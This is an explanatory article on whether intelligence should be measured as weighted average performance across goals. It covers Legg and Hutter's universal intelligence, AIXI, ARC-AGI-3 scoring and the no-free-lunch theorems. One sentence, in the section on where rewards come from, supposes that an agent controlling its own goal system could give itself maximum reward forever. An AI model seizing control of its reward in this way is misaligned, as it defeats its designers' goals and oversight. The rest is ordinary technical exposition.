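# Should intelligence be measured as average performance across all goals?

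## What a goal-averaged measure of intelligence is

A goal-averaged measure of intelligence is a score that adds up how well an agent does on many tasks or goals, multiplying each result by a weight. The overall mark on a school report is a familiar relative, and so are most of the leaderboards that rank AI systems. If agent $\pi$ scores $s_i(\pi)$ on task $i$, and that task carries weight $w_i$, the measure is

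$$S(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,s_i(\pi),$$

where the weights usually add up to 1.

Some researchers hold that a sum of this kind is what intelligence is, not just a convenient summary of it. The best-known proposal, made by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) in *Universal Intelligence*, sums performance over every environment that a computer program can describe and gives simpler environments more weight. Any such score depends on both what the agent can do and what the test's designer decided to count, and it is often hard to tell how much each contributed to a ranking.

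### Where the idea came from

In June 2007 Legg and Hutter published *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which they believed was the largest such collection. It lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Three features recurred. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

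The sentence is older than the collection. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), by the same pair, has it with "general ability" in place of "ability". *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) has the later wording, along with an admission that some researchers will object to it. The sentence is also one of the collection's 18 definitions from AI researchers. The collection is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks.

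Many of the 71 definitions don't mention goals. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and V. A. C. Henmon defined it as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person has. Legg and Hutter answer that reasoning, learning and knowledge matter because they help an agent succeed, and that intelligence is the effect of whichever of these capacities the agent has. Knowledge alone isn't enough, since a library holds a great deal of it but can't use it.

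That answer leaves open whether success at a wide range of goals is intelligence itself or a symptom of some hidden property that makes the success possible. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) brings out this ambiguity. If success is intelligence itself, the weights are part of the definition and can't be wrong, but if there is a hidden property, they are more like the markings on a thermometer and could be inaccurate. Nobody has settled the matter. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviewed six candidate definitions, including reward optimisation and adaptation to an environment, and found that none was widely accepted. Chen preferred one based on predicting the future and benefiting from those predictions.

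### Agent, environment, reward, policy, utility function

Legg and Hutter explain most of the vocabulary with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and the game repeats.

The player is the agent. The environment is everything else in the game: the coins, the tossing and the paying out. It receives the agent's actions (the guesses) and returns observations (how the coins landed) and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, here 1 dollar or 0. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from the history so far, such as "always guess one head" or "count the heads, and change the guess if the coins look biased". Only the policy matters for measurement, so it makes no difference whether a program or a person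 pressing buttons carries it out.

With fair coins, always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, and guessing either zero or two earns 25. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing one head earns only 32 cents a round, while guessing two earns 64. A player who counts past tosses to choose a guess will earn much more with biased coins than one who always guesses one head, but will earn slightly less with fair coins if an unlucky run of tosses misleads them.

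A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. Reward comes from the environment, whereas Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, place the utility function outside both agent and environment, as a statement of the problem the agent's designer wants solved. For example, a parent playing chess against a small child may want to win, or may want to lose narrowly without the child noticing. The utility function is different in each case, even though the board, the rules and the child are the same.

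### Why average at all

One reason is luck, as in another of Legg and Hutter's examples. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player has settled on yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who answers yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might answer no and survive.

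Repeating the same game with new players wouldn't raise the sensible policy's average score, since the gun comes out every time. But the policy does well in the many other games where a pattern that has held for twelve rounds continues to hold. An average over environments can therefore credit good judgement that happened to end badly, but only if the weights make the ordinary games count for more than the deadly ones.

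Specialisation is another reason. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was superb at one task. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. A test of chess alone cannot show that difference.

Jessica Taylor (2025), in *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, argues that scoring every agent by one fixed utility function is a mistake, because a machine that aims to make paperclips isn't unintelligent for producing few staples. Her objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's measure. Their agents face infinitely many environments, but the score in each is always the reward collected, so an agent that skilfully pursues something other than reward scores poorly. Averaging over environments corrects for luck and specialisation but not, by itself, for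 the arbitrary choice of goal.

### Varying the world and varying the goal

"Many tasks" can mean two things. Write $h(\pi,E)$ for the history that results when agent $\pi$ acts in environment $E$. Russell and Subramanian hold the utility function $U$ still and vary the environment, with probability $p(E)$ as the weight:

$$\sum_E p(E)\,U\big(h(\pi,E)\big).$$

One could also hold the environment still and vary the utility function, with weights $q(U)$:

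$$\sum_U q(U)\,U\big(h(\pi,E)\big).$$

If the agent cannot find out which $U$ is in force, it acts the same way for all of them. The history is then the same in every term, so the second sum equals the value of that one history under a single blended utility function, $\sum_U q(U)\,U$. For example, suppose a host pours one cup for each guest, and half the guests want tea and half want coffee. A host who cannot ask gets half of them right on average by always pouring tea, always pouring coffee or tossing a coin, so every policy scores the same. If hosts can ask, one may get every guest right while a clumsier one makes mistakes, so their average scores can differ.

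Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't separate goals from environments, because the environment sends the rewards and so fixes the goal. A kitchen with a tea drinker in it and the same kitchen with a coffee drinker are two different environments. This keeps the framework simple, since a single list of environments covers everything, but it leaves no separate way to ask how an agent would do in the same world with a different goal. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, separates the two by defining "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's expected performance under one distribution over environments and another over goals.

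### Four choices

Anyone who builds a goal-averaged measure has to decide which tasks to include, how to weight them, how to score performance on each one, and whether to tell the agent its goal. The notation in formal definitions sometimes hides these decisions, but they are easy to see in *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small puzzle games for testing AI systems (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

The tasks are 135 games that the foundation's studio made by hand. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and it was kept only if at least two of them finished it. The average therefore excludes games that people cannot solve, even if a machine would find them easy. This rule is reasonable for testing how far machines fall short of people, but odd for testing intelligence in general.

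Every game has equal weight, but the levels within a five-level game count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of its score, because the designers deliberately made the early levels easy. An agent that matches the human pace on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 40% for that game, compared with 60% if the levels had equal weights.

The score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the agent's number, squared. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%, instead of the 10% an unsquared ratio would give. A scoring rule also has to specify how long the test runs. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that,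 so which agent scores higher depends on the length of the test.

Finally, in ARC-AGI-3 the agent is instructed to win but has to work out what winning consists of in each game. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, which would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words, which would exclude any agent without language. They chose to convey the goal through rewards, as an animal trainer does with treats. They concede that this combines solving a task and finding out what the task is in a single score. A low score may mean that the agent was incapable, or only that it never discovered what the tester wanted.

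The score also depends on what the tester counts as part of the agent. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning. A policy is a rule for acting on the history, so a model that can consult more of its own history is a different agent under this measure.

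### Two agents, two rankings

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Agents A and B attempt three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

B scores higher under equal weights and A scores higher under the other weights, though neither agent has changed. A's lead is $0.5\,w_1 - 0.6\,w_3$, so A wins exactly when task 1 has more than 1.2 times the weight of task 3. Task 2 does not affect the lead because the agents tie on it.

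Even with equal weights, the choice of tasks and the way scores are scaled can change which agent leads. If we add a fourth task that is nearly a copy of the first, so that both agents repeat their scores on it, A leads by 0.60 to 0.50 with all four tasks counting equally. If we instead keep the three tasks and square the scores, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its ratios, A leads by about 0.36 to 0.30. ARC-AGI-3 uses a rough test to guard against near-copies. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games are probably too alike.

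The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the problem can't be solved. Someone could build a model of intelligence by sorting all cognitive work into types of task, weighting the types, scoring a system on each and combining the results. For any Model X built this way, they argue, there will be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

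They are right about agents like A and B. But an agent C that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 does at least as well as A and B on every task and better on some, so it scores higher than both under any set of positive weights, squared or not. In that case the average does reflect something about the agents, at least relative to that list of tasks. How often real systems differ in this way is an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to fit this pattern poorly, because they expect it to be better than any human in some domains, worse than most in others, and prone to surprising errors even where it is strong.

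## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter settle all four of the designer's choices at once. They include every environment that a computer program can describe, give simpler environments more weight, score an agent by the total reward it can expect, and leave it to discover each goal from the rewards. The result is a single number, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

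Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the set of permitted environments. The task score $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\mu$. Legg and Hutter named the measure "universal intelligence", but other researchers often call it the Legg-Hutter score.

### What an environment contains

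In this formula, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of every possible observation and reward after any history. In the Two Coins Game from the previous section, a player who guesses one head has a 1/2 probability of seeing one head and getting a reward of 1, and a 1/2 probability of seeing something else and getting 0. For a guess of zero or two heads, these probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4.

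Legg and Hutter admit only computable rules, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These rules can still involve chance, since a very short program can state the odds of a coin toss even though no short program can reproduce a particular long run of tosses. Without the restriction, $E$ would include rules that no finite text could describe and no computer could use in a test. Some critics object that the real universe may not be computable. The reply is that no known physical law, including quantum theory, is uncomputable in this sense, and that even if such a law were found, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

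The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment sends the rewards and so determines what the agent must do to get them. Similarly, a dog in training always wants the treat, whether the trainer gives it for sitting, fetching or staying quiet. An environment in $E$ can reward guessing coin flips, winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

Some people object that a machine that can't choose its own goal is only a powerful optimiser. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that restates and defends the measure, Legg (2008) replies that people may not choose their basic goals either. Someone can decide to become a scientist or a rock star, but the wish may come from a biological drive for status that they didn't choose. Legg calls this account of human motives controversial and doesn't defend it, so his reply shows only that the objection isn't decisive.

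Putting the reward in the environment is also a little odd, since the universe has no built-in rewards and people's pain and pleasure arise inside the body. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a third part, a goal system that reads the state of the environment and issues rewards. They don't want the agent to control this part, since a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, much as a person might take a perfect drug. They include the goal system in the environment to keep the formula simple.

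### Why total reward stops at 1

If rewards could add up without limit, the formula would fail to rank many agents. Over infinitely many rounds, a player who earns 50 cents a round and one who earns 25 cents a round both earn an infinite total. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards, is to discount the future by multiplying a reward $i$ rounds away by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 at ten rounds away and just over 0.004 at a hundred. An agent with this discount has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead.

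Legg and Hutter reject this remedy because for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also want one definition of intelligence, not a different one for every value of $\gamma$. So they include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

The ordinary Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever, but other versions obey it. One version pays $2^{-k}$ for a correct guess in round $k$, so 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average total of 0.5, and always guessing two earns 0.25. This version hardly tests learning, because less than a thousandth of the money remains after round ten. A second version pays 1/1000 for each correct guess in the first 1,000 rounds and nothing after that. If each coin lands heads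 80% of the time, always guessing one head earns 0.32 on average, while a player who guesses one for 20 rounds, notices the bias and switches to two earns about 0.63.

Both versions are in $E$, and so is every other reward schedule that a program can describe. Legg concludes that $E$ in effect represents every possible preference between early and late rewards. But schedules with short programs get more weight than schedules with long ones, so choosing the weights still involves choosing a horizon.

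### Why the weights cannot be equal

There are infinitely many environments in $E$. If each had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had a weight of zero, every agent would score zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others. This argument doesn't determine which ones, so Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

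Legg and Hutter compare an agent in an unfamiliar environment with someone taking an IQ test who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and has to give the next number. Most people say 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and it gives 58 for $k = 5$. The examiners mark 58 as wrong because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simpler rule. A test meant to credit this preference has to give simple environments more weight, so that agents who expect simple rules do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

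To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object $x$:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):\mathcal U(p)=x\}$$

In this definition $p$ is a program written in 0s and 1s, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $\mathcal U$ is the reference machine that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. A typical irregular string of a trillion digits has a complexity of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the string produces it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies its rule.

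Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 30-bit program about one billionth. On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1. Since $V$ also lies between 0 and 1, so does $\Upsilon$.

No program can compute $K$ for every object, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be run as a test. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined it by a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

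A second weakness is that $K$ depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine increases $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. But Legg and Hutter concede that changing it can still alter which of two agents scores higher. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argues that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained.

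### Judgement, luck and difficulty

These weights explain how the formula can reward the intelligent choice in the banknote game, which is to keep saying yes, even though it proves fatal in round 13. A program for "yes always pays" is shorter than one for "yes pays, except in round 13, when it kills", so the harmless game has more weight. In a mirror-image game, the questioner shoots anyone who says no in round 13. This game's program is about as long as the original's, so the two deadly games roughly cancel out, and the harmless one gives saying yes the higher average score.

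An intelligent agent need not always act on the simplest explanation. Legg points out that when many slightly more complex hypotheses support a different action, they may together be more probable than the simple one.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. They imagine an environment full of intricate connections between actions and observations that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. The program that describes it is long, but an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. By this standard, finding the prime factors of an enormous number is easy, because a short program can try every possible divisor in turn, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Neither measure takes computing time into account.

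Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity because Occam's razor is about how likely a hypothesis is to be true, not how much it would help the agent. Legg later acknowledged that weighting environments by the complexity of their simplest good solution might have some merit. The harm from using the environment's own complexity is limited, since an environment in which every agent gets full marks adds the same amount to every score and cannot affect a ranking.

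### From the random agent to the planner

Legg and Hutter check the formula by asking whether it ranks some simple agents sensibly. They argue from the patterns each agent can exploit and don't calculate any scores, which would require $K$.

An agent that acts at random ranks last, unless some agent is trying to do badly. It gets some reward in environments that give reward regardless of its actions, but it never takes advantage of a pattern. A simple learner ranks above it. This learner keeps a table with statistics on the rewards that followed each pair of observation and action. In 90% of rounds it picks the action with the best record after the latest observation, and otherwise it picks at random. This is enough to learn which guess earns the most reward when a coin is biased.

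The learner's table isn't enough in a game with two actions, up and down, that gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate. But the agent observes only the reward, so the table has one entry for up and one for down and can't record that up is good only after down. The learner tends to settle on one action and repeat it, which brings no reward. A random agent does better on average because it switches half the time.

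The next agent bases its statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards. It can tell "up after down" from "up after up", so it learns to alternate. Legg and Hutter rank it above the simple learner because it can adapt to every regularity the simple learner can, and to others.

Both learners look only one reward ahead, so they do poorly in an environment modeled on a playground slide. In round $k$, an agent at the bottom of the slide can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for a reward of 0. If it climbs, it slides back down in the next round whatever it does, and receives $2^{-k-1}$. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, whereas one that climbs at every opportunity collects 1/3, more than five times as much. The learners mostly rest, because climbing brings no immediate reward. A fourth agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards before it acts, so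 it climbs.

These examples make the order plausible but don't prove it, because they show only that each agent succeeds somewhere the previous one fails, not that its weighted total is higher. A larger table also takes longer to fill, so the agent with more memory may learn more slowly in games where it needed only the latest observation, and a slow start loses a lot of reward when the early rounds offer the most. Legg and Hutter conclude that the more flexible agent has a higher score directly from the claim that it does better "in general", though they say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

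### Why Deep Blue ranks so low

Deep Blue, the chess computer, ranks far below the simple learner, even though the learner would lose every game of chess. Deep Blue would score very well in an environment that consists of chess, but the weight of that environment is tiny. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10^-301. Deep Blue can only play chess, so it fails in the coin game, the alternating game and countless others with much shorter programs, which therefore carry far more weight.

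An agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… also scores higher than Deep Blue, which Legg admits is counterintuitive. Legg explains in the thesis that the measure strongly emphasises simple problems. Such odd results come up only with artificial constructions like chess machines, Legg argues, since anyone who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. Legg adds that by this standard AI had gone backwards by 2008, because researchers had moved from general systems for simple reasoning to narrow systems for specific problems.

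The simple learner does better than Deep Blue in a great many environments, so it would score higher under any weights that didn't concentrate heavily on chess. But the sequence predictor and Deep Blue are both specialists, so which one ranks higher depends almost entirely on how much the designer thinks chess should count compared with predicting a row of zeros.

Legg and Hutter don't try to place humans on the scale. A person should do well in simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter speculate that some learning algorithms might score about as well as people or better.

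### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

At the top is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built by combining two existing theories. Sequential decision theory explains how to act when one knows the odds, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction explains how to predict when one doesn't. The thesis shows how AIXI relates to the score. Suppose that, instead of testing an agent in every environment separately, we put it in a single blended environment $\xi$, which turns out to be $\mu$ with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ (and pays nothing if none of them comes up). The agent's expected reward in the blend is then exactly the weighted average:

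$$\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi$$

The agent with the highest universal intelligence is therefore the one that does best in the blend of environments. Its observations give it clues about which environment it is in, whereas the host must pour tea or coffee without asking.

AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis and giving simpler ones higher probability. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising those of the environments that predicted the result well and lowering the rest. It then considers every possible course of future actions and responses, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In the Two Coins Game, a long run of double heads would shift its probabilities towards biased coins, and it would start guessing two. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an unfamiliar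 action has a high expected reward whenever the information it provides is likely to be useful later.

Even so, AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. Legg repeats an example of Hutter's in which the agent must guess between two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, with no way back. An agent that always takes the left door does perfectly in one version and gets nothing when the doors are swapped. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under these particular weights. Strictly speaking, this holds for a modified AIXI, because the version Legg first presents discounts future rewards and the score does not.

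AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter describes a limited version that is superior to any agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ units of time per round, but it needs time on the order of $t\cdot2^l$. Even for $l=100$, that is about $10^{30}$ times $t$. Much cruder approximations run on ordinary computers.

The score derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter had already defined with AIXI at its head, so AIXI's first place is not an independent check on the formula. A theorem about universal agents, which are built in the same way as AIXI but for a chosen class of environments, provides better support. If any single agent can learn to behave optimally throughout the class, the universal agent for that class will too. This result concerns the agent's abilities, whatever we decide to call intelligence, although Legg notes that it covers only the long run and not how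 quickly the agent learns.

### Replies to critics

Legg and Hutter report that the most common early reaction to their idea was that it is obviously wrong, and that one of them chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street without getting an explanation. The second most common was that the idea is obviously right and everybody already knows it. Legg and Hutter agree that the equation follows fairly easily if one accepts reinforcement learning as the framework and adds Occam's razor, but say that the real work is arguing that what it describes is intelligence.

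A more serious objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. It behaves intelligently but seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They give a similar answer to John Searle, who used his Chinese room argument to claim that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. They say understanding matters to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines only if it affects performance, in which case the score already reflects it.

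Legg and Hutter also don't count efficiency. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

These replies treat success as intelligence itself, not as a sign of something hidden. But the argument for the weights was that a test should credit people and machines for using Occam's razor, which is a way of reasoning, and the lookup table gets the same credit without reasoning at all. The two positions are compatible only if Occam's razor matters because it leads to success. Whether it leads to success depends on whether the environments that matter to us are mostly simple.

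Legg also considers people whose intelligence doesn't show in what they achieve, such as someone thinking quietly in a dark room, or Stephen Hawking without his wheelchair and talking computer. He answers that calling an agent intelligent means it would behave intelligently in some reasonable test set-up. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which set-ups are reasonable, and the formula leaves that choice out. GPT-6 Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 came from such a decision.

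### How researchers use the score in 2026

Genewein and colleagues published their Google DeepMind report on the future of AI in June 2026 and revised it later that year. Its authors include both inventors of the score, and they use it to help ground two loose terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human activity. To illustrate how demanding the ASI standard is, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

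The score gives a continuous scale on which ASI lies well above AGI and AIXI is the upper limit. Genewein and colleagues conclude that they don't need to set an exact threshold for either term, and they call their use of the score "not literal". In practice, the score does not define AGI or ASI. Both are defined relative to what people can do at tasks people care about, whereas the score covers every computable task and gives the most weight to those with the shortest programs. A system could therefore improve a lot at the tasks people care about without its score rising nearly as much, or the reverse.

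They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI starts with no experience, and any reward it misses while learning lowers its score. It should therefore be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm, judged over a whole lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a large neural network might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because it is more specialised. Genewein and colleagues say that as the set of tasks broadens, AIXI is guaranteed to eventually overtake more specialised algorithms.

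For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that makes such tasks more probable without excluding the others. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had already suggested one way to do this, which is to replace $K(\mu)$ with $K(\mu|D)$, the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that can draw on background knowledge $D$, such as Wikipedia. A program for chess could then take the rules from the encyclopedia instead of spelling them out. The shorter program would make chess count for more in the measure, so the same Deep Blue would score higher.

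## The no-free-lunch theorems and the dispute over general intelligence

Legg and Hutter could not weight environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. Equal weights are possible with a finite list of tasks, but for a large family of problems they give every method the same average score, so the average carries no information about the agent. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in the 1990s and called it a no-free-lunch theorem. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and three co-authors cite it as one reason to argue that a truly general intelligence is not feasible.

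### What the theorem covers

According to Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Goldberg presented evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection, as robust methods that succeed on a wide range of problems, while traditional methods succeed only on a narrow class. Wolpert and Macready replied in a 1995 report with the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no algorithm does better than another over all possible problems. Their *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) sets out the proof and its consequences.

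The no-free-lunch theorems are about search. A function assigns a value to each of a finite number of points, and the searcher doesn't know the function. The searcher checks a point, learns its value, chooses the next point based on everything found so far, and continues. An oil company drilling a series of test wells works in roughly this way. A search method is a policy because it is a rule for choosing the next point from the points and values already seen.

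A method's score may depend only on the list of values it has found, such as the highest value after ten looks. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, the theorem states that for any two methods $a$ and $b$, any number of looks $m$, any scoring rule $c$ and any score $k$,

$$\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,b))\big).$$

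Here $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that method $a$ gets from its first $m$ evaluations of function $f$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the score equals $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each side therefore counts the functions on which a method scores exactly $k$. Because the counts agree for every $k$, the two methods have the same average score, the same number of excellent results, and the same number of terrible ones.

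Averaged over all functions, a search method that climbs does no better than one that descends or one that picks points at random. Wolpert and Macready point out how strange this is, because someone looking for the highest point would expect climbing to work better than either.

### Eight functions on three points

The smallest interesting case is easy to check by hand. Suppose three points in a row each have a value of 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1. We can write each of the eight possible functions as a string, so 011 is the function with a 0 at point 1 and a 1 at points 2 and 3.

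One method always looks at point 1 and then at point 2. Another looks at point 2 first, then at point 3 if it found a 0 or point 1 if it found a 1.

| Function | Values found in fixed order | Values found by adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

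Both methods find a 1 within two looks in 6 of the 8 cases. The fixed order fails on 000 and 001, and the adaptive one fails on 000 and 100. Each of the four possible results appears twice in each column, so no scoring rule could rank one method above the other.

This is because the values the searcher has seen give no information about the remaining points. After one look, four functions still fit, and at each unseen point two of them have a 0 and two have a 1. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same argument about prediction. Suppose a learner starts by treating every assignment of $k$ possible labels to $n$ inputs as equally likely, and then sees the labels of $m$ inputs. There are $k^{n-m}$ functions left, of which $k^{n-m-1}$ give any particular label to a new input. The probability of each label is therefore still $1/k$, however many examples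 the learner has seen. The paper traces the problem to David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

The tie also depends on counting only looks at new points. Wolpert and Macready count this way because any method can avoid repeats by keeping a record. Many real methods don't keep one, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) examines what happens to the theorem when methods may revisit points. In the example, suppose a searcher with no memory picks one of the three points at random each time. Its second look repeats the first a third of the time, so on average it finds a 1 within two looks in two thirds of cases, compared with three quarters for the methods in the table. Here a flat average over all eight functions does distinguish between agents, because it is lower for one that forgets where it has looked.

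Computing time doesn't count either, so a method that takes a year to choose each point ties with one that takes a second. A score that penalised computing time would rank the faster method higher, again without favouring any of the functions.

Two methods with equal averages can also have unequal head-to-head records. Suppose A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three functions, and B scores 2, 3 and 1. Their sets of scores, and so their averages, are the same, but B beats A twice by one point, and A beats B once by two. A user who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind the alternative should choose A. Wolpert and Macready prove by example that head-to-head records need not be symmetric, though they describe their understanding of such cases as very preliminary.

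### Which sets of tasks produce a tie

Now suppose the searcher will meet only functions whose values never fall from left to right: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Looking first at point 3 finds a 1 in 3 of the 4 cases, compared with 2 for point 2 and 1 for point 1. Starting elsewhere never finds a 1 sooner than starting at point 3 on any of the four functions, so the searcher doesn't have to do worse on one task to do well on another.

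Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, when every function in a set counts equally, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any of its functions' values among the points always gives a function in the set. For example, {001, 010, 100} is closed, and any method finds the 1 on its first look for one of the three functions. The set of non-decreasing functions isn't closed, because shuffling 001 can give 100.

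Igel and Toussaint calculate how long a search on a closed set will take on average, whatever the search method. If $n$ of the $|X|$ points are solutions, finding one takes an average of $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ looks. With one solution, that is 2 looks for three points and about 500,000 for a million points.

Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that closed sets make up a negligible share of all possible sets of functions. With 0/1 functions on three points, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, or about 6%. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are closed, and with ten points, about 2,000 of more than $10^{308}$.

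This count treats all sets of functions as equally likely, which is no more obviously right than treating all functions as equally likely. Igel and Toussaint's other reason is better. In most real problems some points are neighbours, and neighbouring points tend to have similar values. For example, the ground one step away is usually about as high as the ground here. A set of functions that excludes jumps from the lowest value to the highest between neighbours can't be closed under permutation, because some permutation would put those two values next to each other.

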